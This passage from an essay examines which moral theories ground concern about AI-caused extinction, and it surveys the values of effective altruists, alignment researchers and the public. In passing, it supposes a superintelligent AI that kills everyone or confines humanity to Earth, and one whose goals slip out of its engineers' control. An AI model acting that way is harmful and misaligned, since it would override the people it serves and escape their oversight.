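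Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that human beings are the only creatures we know of who can take moral responsibility for their actions. Without them there would be no morality in the physical world, so he proposed a duty never to destroy the possibility of such beings existing in the future. He concluded that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole. That rule would forbid launching a superintelligent system at the odds Bostrom considers, however long people might live if it went well. But Jonas has to explain why we have a duty to keep moral agents in existence, since if they all disappeared, nobody would be left to fail in it.

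The last of these accounts is based on obligations to the dead. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that even a unanimous decision to end humanity would wrong the people who made sacrifices for posterity. In their main example, a stranger, Michael, gives Jeff part of his liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies four months later. If Jeff has wronged Michael by wasting the gift, a generation that ended humanity would wrong its ancestors in a similar way.

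In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Finneron-Burns objected that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice, and that the argument assumes without support that people benefit from being brought into existence. She also denied that one can betray somebody's trust without a prior agreement. She thought that if she gave her neighbours a million dollars in the hope that they would pay for their children's education, and they bought a new kitchen instead, they would not have betrayed her.

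Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, answer that the neighbours did betray her trust, though perhaps with good justification, and that a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile. As for benefiting from existence, they point out that people are grateful to Stanislav Petrov, who helped avert a nuclear war during a false alarm, even though many of them would never have been born if the war had happened. They accept that nobody has to make a greater sacrifice than the original one. This makes the duty modest, so it can explain why ending humanity would be ungrateful, but hardly why it would be among the worst things people could do.

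These views differ most over extinctions that cause no suffering. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes", while Benatar would welcome it.

| View | Sudden, painless killing of everyone | Everyone freely chooses to have no children |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Bad, mainly because of the lost future | Bad if future lives would have been good |
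| Equivalence view | Bad if death harms the person who dies | Not bad |
| Finneron-Burns's contractualism | Wrong | Not wrong if it harms nobody alive |
| Scheffler | Bad, though nobody has time to despair | A loss of much that people value |
| Frick | Bad | Bad |
| Jonas | Wrong | Wrong |
| Kaczmarek and Beard | Wrong | Wrong |
| Benatar's pro-extinctionism | Wrong to bring about | Good |

The warnings about AI are about people being killed. Among those whose views appear in the table, only equivalence theorists who agree with Epicurus that a painless death harms nobody could excuse such killing.

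### Ord's five foundations

Ord used several of these arguments in *The Precipice*, which gives five reasons for concern about existential risk. A catastrophe could kill everyone alive, and it could deprive humanity of its future. It would also violate a duty to past generations, since each generation inherits its ancestors' work and holds it in trust for its descendants. Ord also judges humanity's character as if it were a single person, and argues that a civilisation that risks everything for short-term gain lacks virtues such as prudence and patience. Lastly, humans may be the only moral agents in the universe, which would give their survival cosmic significance. Only the argument about the future requires counting people who do not yet exist, and even that one doesn't require adding up their happiness.

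Cremer and Kemp (2024), in the later version of *Democratising Risk*, accept that many moral theories give reasons to prevent extinction. They object to Ord's use of the word "potential" in his definition of existential risk, because he doesn't specify what that potential is. Ord hopes that humanity will first make itself safe and then take its time to decide this, in a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to our potential without some idea of what it is. They argue that, in practice, Ord relies on total utilitarian and transhumanist ideals. The last chapter of his book dwells on settling space, and he counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe. Someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality might not find a long future without industry abhorrent.

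Critics are right that "potential" is not a neutral word, but it need not be a utilitarian one. A person who values scientific discovery or artistic achievement could also regret permanent stagnation, regardless of how much happiness there was in total. The objection matters most for outcomes in which people survive. Suppose an AI kept ten billion people healthy and free on Earth for a billion years but never let them leave. Bostrom would probably count that as an existential catastrophe, while many other people would think it a wonderful future. There would be no such disagreement if the AI killed them all.

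### Yudkowsky on the complexity of value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays helped found the field of AI safety, has long denied that only happiness matters. In "Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)" (2007), he considered a pill that would give a scientist the joy of making a discovery without the discovery. He thought something would be missing, because he values both the joy and the real discovery. He also values freedom, love and art, and does not think they reduce to one another or to happiness. This is value pluralism, the view that several different things matter in themselves.

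In "Value is Fragile" (2009), Yudkowsky argued that a future could lose almost all its worth by lacking just one human value. In his best example, minds that shared every human value except the desire for novelty might find the single best experience and repeat it for ever. A superintelligent AI with almost the right goals could therefore produce a worthless future. A utilitarian who cares only about pleasure might be delighted by a galaxy of simple minds in permanent bliss, but Yudkowsky would consider it a catastrophe.

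But Yudkowsky is close to the utilitarians on whether to add up benefits and harms across people, which is a separate question from what makes a life good. In "Torture vs. Dust Specks" (2007), he compared torturing one person for fifty years with putting a speck of dust in the eyes of an unimaginably large number of people, and preferred the torture. That answer requires believing that enough tiny harms add up to more than a terrible one. Critics therefore have a point about Yudkowsky when they say that AI safety began with people who multiply small stakes by vast populations, but not when they say that he treats human beings as containers for pleasure.

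His argument about fragile values also works without the large numbers. Someone who cares only about their own grandchildren could accept it, since they would not want those grandchildren to spend their lives repeating one pleasant moment.

### Moral uncertainty

Effective altruists often answer the charge of utilitarianism by saying that they are unsure which moral theory is right. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) discuss how to act in that position in their book *Moral Uncertainty*. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) defends a common proposal, which is to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. For each option, one multiplies its value under each theory by the probability one gives to that theory being true, and adds up the results. People reason similarly when they insure their homes, because a fire is unlikely but would be very costly.

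Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, show that this method can lead to the option favoured by the "total view", which is total utilitarianism without the demand that people always maximise well-being. When the possible future population is large enough, the method ranks that option above those favoured by the total view's usual rivals, however low one's credence in the total view, provided it is above zero.

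In one of their examples, humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people in each century. The present generation can give up 0.1 per cent of its lifetime well-being to lower the chance of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. The sacrifice costs as much well-being as seven million whole lives contain. A million years at seven billion people per century makes 70 trillion future people, so the expected gain is 700 million lives. Suppose that a person divides her credence between the total view, which puts the net benefit at 693 million lives, and a person-affecting view, which counts only the loss of seven million. If her credence in the total view is 5 per cent, the expected value is

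0.05 × 693 million − 0.95 × 7 million = 28 million lives.

She should therefore make the sacrifice, even though she is 95 per cent sure it does more harm than good. She breaks even at a credence of 1 per cent. In a similar example about settling 100,000 planets, a credence of about 1 in 100 million would be enough.

This weakens the appeal to moral uncertainty as a reply to critics. An effective altruist who sincerely denies being a utilitarian can still end up, by this method, doing much of what a total utilitarian would do. But the result depends on a long expected future. If humanity could expect only another five centuries, as it roughly could at Thorstad's constant risk of 20 per cent per century, the gain would fall to 350,000 lives, and even the total view would count against the sacrifice. The method also doesn't change the decision when a precaution is worth taking for the sake of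 living people alone.

Greaves and Ord say one could reasonably see their result as a reason to reject the method. They consider an extreme case in which a mugger promises any reward you like in exchange for your wallet. If the promised reward is large enough, handing over your wallet has a high expected value even if you almost certainly won't receive the reward, yet it seems foolish. They think precautions against extinction are more like home insurance, since an honest inquirer should probably give the total view a credence of at least 1 per cent. But they also find that their method leads to something close to the "repugnant conclusion", that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than billions of very happy people. They concede that this may be a good reason to change the method, at least for tiny probabilities of enormous stakes.

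One remedy is to follow the theory one thinks most likely to be true. Greaves and Ord object that someone with only 10 per cent credence in her favourite theory might then choose an option that she is 90 per cent sure is much worse.

Another approach is to rescale the theories so that none dominates just because it assigns larger stakes. If the choice above matters equally on both views, so that the sacrifice is worth 1 on the total view and −1 on the person-affecting view, its expected value is 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9, and the person with 5 per cent credence in the total view should refuse it. But rescaling each choice separately ignores the possibility that some choices matter more than others. Rescaling over a wider set of choices avoids this problem, but the result depends on which choices one includes, and the total view can still dominate under some versions.

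Bostrom suggested a moral parliament in 2009, and Toby Newberry and Ord later developed the idea. Each moral theory has delegates in an imagined assembly in proportion to one's credence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote. With five seats in a hundred, supporters of the total view could not impose their policy, but they could give way on questions that matter more to others in return for some spending to reduce the risk of extinction. This method does not require comparing the stakes across theories, but the outcome depends on how the delegates bargain and on which decisions they consider together. An assembly of the views described here would easily pass a cheap measure to stop an AI from killing everyone, but it would need a great deal of bargaining to pass the plan in Greaves and Ord's example, which would settle the galaxy by cutting everyone's quality of life by 10 per cent for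 a century.

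## What do people who worry about AI actually value?

Almost any moral view gives a reason to prevent an AI catastrophe, but the people who try hardest to prevent one might still be utilitarians who care mostly about the far future. Researchers have asked effective altruists about their moral beliefs several times. They know less about the values of AI safety researchers, and pollsters who ask members of the public how worried they are about AI rarely ask why.

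### Effective altruists

Effective altruists are far more likely than philosophers to be consequentialists. Rethink Charity surveyed 2,513 effective altruists in 2019, and 80.7 per cent identified with consequentialism, especially its utilitarian form. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, published as PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 31 per cent of 1,741 philosophers accepted or leaned towards consequentialism. Slightly more chose deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, and 37 per cent chose virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Philosophers could choose more than one theory, and only 21 per cent chose consequentialism alone.

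Rethink Charity mostly surveyed people who follow effective altruist media, but that bias is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Critics who call effective altruism a largely utilitarian movement are right. But a consequentialist can hold a person-affecting view, so the figure doesn't show how many effective altruists worry about AI because of its effects on future generations.

The 2022 EA Survey came closer to that question by asking roughly 3,000 people whether our effect on the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good. Forty-six per cent agreed and 37 per cent disagreed. Only 27 per cent agreed that most of the future's expected value lies in the experiences of digital minds or other non-biological beings, the assumption behind Bostrom's largest numbers.

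*EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) reports newer answers from about 1,850 people. Respondents again split into two groups over longtermism, and average agreement with it had fallen by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Yet about 70 per cent called AI risk a top or near-top priority, roughly the same share as for global health and poverty. Even if 46 per cent were still longtermists and all of them rated AI risk this highly, about a third of the people who gave it that rating would not have been longtermists.

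Longtermists do rate AI risk more highly than other effective altruists do. In 2022, four beliefs tended to go together: that the long-term future matters most, that it is fine to support projects with a low probability of a high impact, that one should be roughly neutral about risk, and that most future value lies in digital minds. People who held these beliefs gave more priority to AI risk and less to global poverty. The four beliefs together accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in how strongly people preferred longtermist causes to others. Pedersen and Moss found much the same pattern in 2024.

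The four beliefs were much less strongly associated with support for preventing pandemics, although an engineered pandemic could also end humanity. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that 62 per cent of respondents in 2024 gave biosecurity a top or near-top priority, whatever they thought about the long-term future. People who had lived through covid did not need a philosophical argument to fear a pandemic. AI was a more speculative danger, and those who gave it high priority also tended to reject the idea that effective altruists should defer to mainstream experts. The link between longtermism and AI may therefore come partly from a willingness to follow unusual arguments, and only partly from concern for future people.

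One reader of the 2024 results asked why anyone would class AI risk as a longtermist cause when so many effective altruists expect the danger within ten years. Pedersen and Moss replied that people who gave AI a high priority also assigned almost twice as large a share of resources to longtermist causes. But the questionnaire option was labelled "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", so someone who feared AI only because of the danger to people alive today would have had good reason to choose it. Pedersen and Moss had better evidence in the finding that people who agreed with the explicit statement about the long-term future were clearly more likely to prioritise AI.

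A user of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, raised the related puzzle of why person-affecting views seem less common among people who expect doom than among people who work on poverty. The ethical question of whether future people count is different from the factual question of whether AI will kill everyone. If people's answers to the two are independent, person-affecting views should be equally common in both groups.

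One reply was that beliefs about AI can make longtermism more plausible. Longtermism can guide action only if people can affect the distant future, and preventing an imminent extinction is the clearest way to do that. Another reply came from someone sympathetic to person-affecting views, who put the chance of extinction from AI at between 1 and 5 per cent over 30 years. They considered that high, but preferred to work on problems that mainly hurt the poor, where they expected to do more good without the risk of speeding up AI. There is probably also a selection effect, since longtermists went looking for threats to humanity's future and so read the arguments about AI first. Any of these could produce the pattern even if most people who fear AI are worried about people alive today.

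### AI safety researchers

In 2024 the software company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and about 250 effective altruists who do other work. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, so the sample probably leaves out researchers with no ties to either community.

Respondents completed a questionnaire that measures three moral concerns: traditionalism, compassion (empathy, fairness and care for the vulnerable) and liberty (personal freedom and resistance to government control). Both the effective altruists and the researchers scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion. The effective altruists scored significantly higher than the researchers on compassion, while the researchers scored higher on liberty.

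AE Studio did not report asking respondents whether they were utilitarians, and these scores are a poor substitute. Many utilitarians, including John Stuart Mill, have been liberals, so a high score for liberty might suggest a belief in individual rights but does not rule out utilitarianism. More than 70 per cent of the combined sample also showed a strong willingness to wait for a larger sum of money. AE Studio thought this fitting for "rationalist longtermist thinkers", but patience with one's own money is different from concern for people who do not yet exist.

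Only about a quarter of the effective altruists in the sample agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's primary focus, although they predicted that over 40 per cent would. The actual share is well below the 46 per cent who endorsed longtermism in 2022, partly because the questions differ. AE Studio's researchers explained in the discussion under *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* that they had relied on two statements about the movement's priorities. A person can accept longtermism in principle and still want the movement to spend most of its money on malaria. If effective altruists overestimate how longtermist their colleagues are, it is not surprising that outsiders do too.

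### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, did more damage to effective altruism than any other utilitarian. In 2022 FTX's charitable arm gave well over $100 million to projects meant to improve the long-term future, including work on AI safety. FTX went bankrupt that November with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

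In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying this one. Bankman-Fried was willing to play repeatedly. Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2 per cent. After ten rounds the expected number is 1.22, but the chance that any Earth is left is about 1 in 840.

Someone who would play this game should also be willing to launch a superintelligent system with a 49 per cent chance of killing everyone, if success would more than double the value of the world and no safer option existed. Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk therefore fits the people racing to build AI at least as well as it fits those who want to stop them.

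After FTX collapsed, critics accused Sam Bankman-Fried of naive utilitarianism, which means breaking ordinary moral rules whenever doing so seems to produce more good than harm. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, testified that he called himself a utilitarian and thought the only rule that mattered was to maximise utility. But when the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper asked him days after the bankruptcy whether his talk about ethics had been mostly a front, he more or less agreed. It is therefore hard to be sure that utilitarianism motivated him, even though critics cite his case most often.

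MacAskill had introduced Bankman-Fried to effective altruism and advised his foundation. On the day of the bankruptcy, MacAskill wrote that effective altruists should oppose "ends justify the means" reasoning, and pointed to passages in *What We Owe the Future* that warned against it. In his own interview with Cowen, he had found it hard to justify refusing the double-or-nothing game altogether, though he added that he gave weight to several moral views and would want much better odds.

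Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote two months before the FTX collapse that maximising anything is dangerous when people are unsure what to maximise. He thought effective altruists avoided trouble mainly by moderating their principles. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that people should keep rules against cheating and killing even when they feel sure that breaking them would do more good, because people easily find noble excuses for seizing power. He later advised people to go "three-quarters of the way from deontology to utilitarianism and then stop".

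These replies answer the charge of naive utilitarianism better than the charge of utilitarianism in general. Yudkowsky defends rules by appealing to their consequences, and many consequentialists accept a similar argument. In the PhilPapers survey, 31 per cent of philosophers leaned towards consequentialism, but only 22 per cent would push a man off a bridge to save five others.

Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk was a minority view in the movement, but not a rare one. In the 2022 EA Survey, 37 per cent of respondents endorsed being roughly neutral about risk, even if that raised the odds of achieving nothing, and 41 per cent rejected it. That question was about the risk of wasting one's own efforts, though, and people who accept that risk may well refuse to risk destroying the Earth.

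### Advocates with other reasons

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for a general audience, and the title states their reason for concern. Their argument is mostly about how little control engineers have over the goals an AI system develops, and a reader does not need to value future people to be alarmed by it. Yudkowsky also cares about what happens to the rest of the universe, so the book is better evidence of what he thinks will persuade the public than of everything that motivates him.

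A month later, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The statement first lists concerns about people becoming economically obsolete and losing power, then about freedom, dignity and national security, and finally about extinction. Tallinn co-founded the institute, so critics can fairly trace the statement to the movement they describe. But the signatories included people who are unlikely to share a moral theory, such as Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and the Franciscan friar Paolo Benanti also signed.

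Religious leaders have usually talked about dignity. Two days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that AI poses new challenges for the defence of "human dignity, justice and labour". That January, the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* had raised the survival of humanity in connection with autonomous weapons. The Catholic Church formally rejects consequentialism, so nobody can attribute its concern to a utilitarian calculation.

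Some American politicians object to AI partly because they dislike the ideologies in Torres and Gebru's bundle. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator and an evangelical Christian, attacked transhumanism in a speech in September 2025 and presented AI as a threat to ordinary workers and their liberty. The next month, the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, started a campaign about jobs, surveillance and workers' say over new technology. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, wanted to slow AI down until there were rules to stop it "from doing grave harm", according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

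Many of these people are not mainly worried about extinction. We can't learn much about why some people fear that AI will kill everyone from a union leader who fears that it will cause mass unemployment. The scientists and public figures who signed the 2025 statement are better evidence because it lists extinction among its concerns, but a signature doesn't show which concern mattered most to each signer.

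### The public

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans in September 2026 were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38 per cent who were very concerned. Fifty-two per cent were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent were more worried about AI agents acting on their own.

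*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults from the same month. In it, 64 per cent thought development was too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

Reporters sometimes ask people for the reasons that polls leave out. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota whose main concern is losing his job. He can imagine self-driving trucks running on the interstate all day and night. A few quotations cannot represent the country, but such worries are common and are not about the far future.

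Even the answers about extinction are hard to interpret. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27 per cent of whom thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6 per cent of all the voters polled named AI as one of their top two issues, so at least three-quarters of those who called extinction likely did not. Anyone who firmly expected AI to kill their family would surely rank it higher, whatever their moral theory, so many of these voters were probably expressing unease rather than a settled prediction.

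Changes over time also suggest that moral philosophy has little to do with concern about AI. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of American liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. News about AI and the politics surrounding it are more plausible explanations for the rise than liberals becoming utilitarians in three years.

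### Do people find extinction uniquely bad?

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people share Parfit's judgement about the last survivors. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, questioned 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. In the main experiment, participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order from best to worst then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

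Only 23 per cent of the British participants chose the second difference, and so found extinction uniquely bad. As Parfit had guessed, most people disagreed with him. Their answers are close to what an equivalence theorist would say, since killing the first 80 per cent causes four times as many deaths as killing the remaining 20. Participants still thought that people should prevent extinction.

Other groups of participants saw different versions. When the victims were zebras instead of humans, 44 per cent found extinction uniquely bad. When the catastrophe made people sterile but killed nobody, 47 per cent did. Prompting participants to consider the long-term consequences also raised the share, which reached 77 per cent among those told that the survivors would build a long-lasting utopia. Many people seem to value humanity's future but think about it less when they are considering billions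 of deaths.

Schubert and colleagues also asked a small sample of people committed to reducing existential risk, and a large majority found extinction uniquely bad. This supports the critics, because it shows that people in the field tend to see a loss in extinction that most of the public overlooks. But Frick and other philosophers who reject total utilitarianism would give the same answer, and participants did not have to explain their reasons.

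In a preprint, *How important is the end of humanity?*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that the typical American participant put the chance of human extinction this century at 5 per cent, and thought the chance would have to be around 30 per cent before preventing extinction became society's very highest priority. A strong longtermist who expected humanity to have a long future would make it the highest priority at a small fraction of 1 per cent. The same researchers have since returned to the subject in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026).
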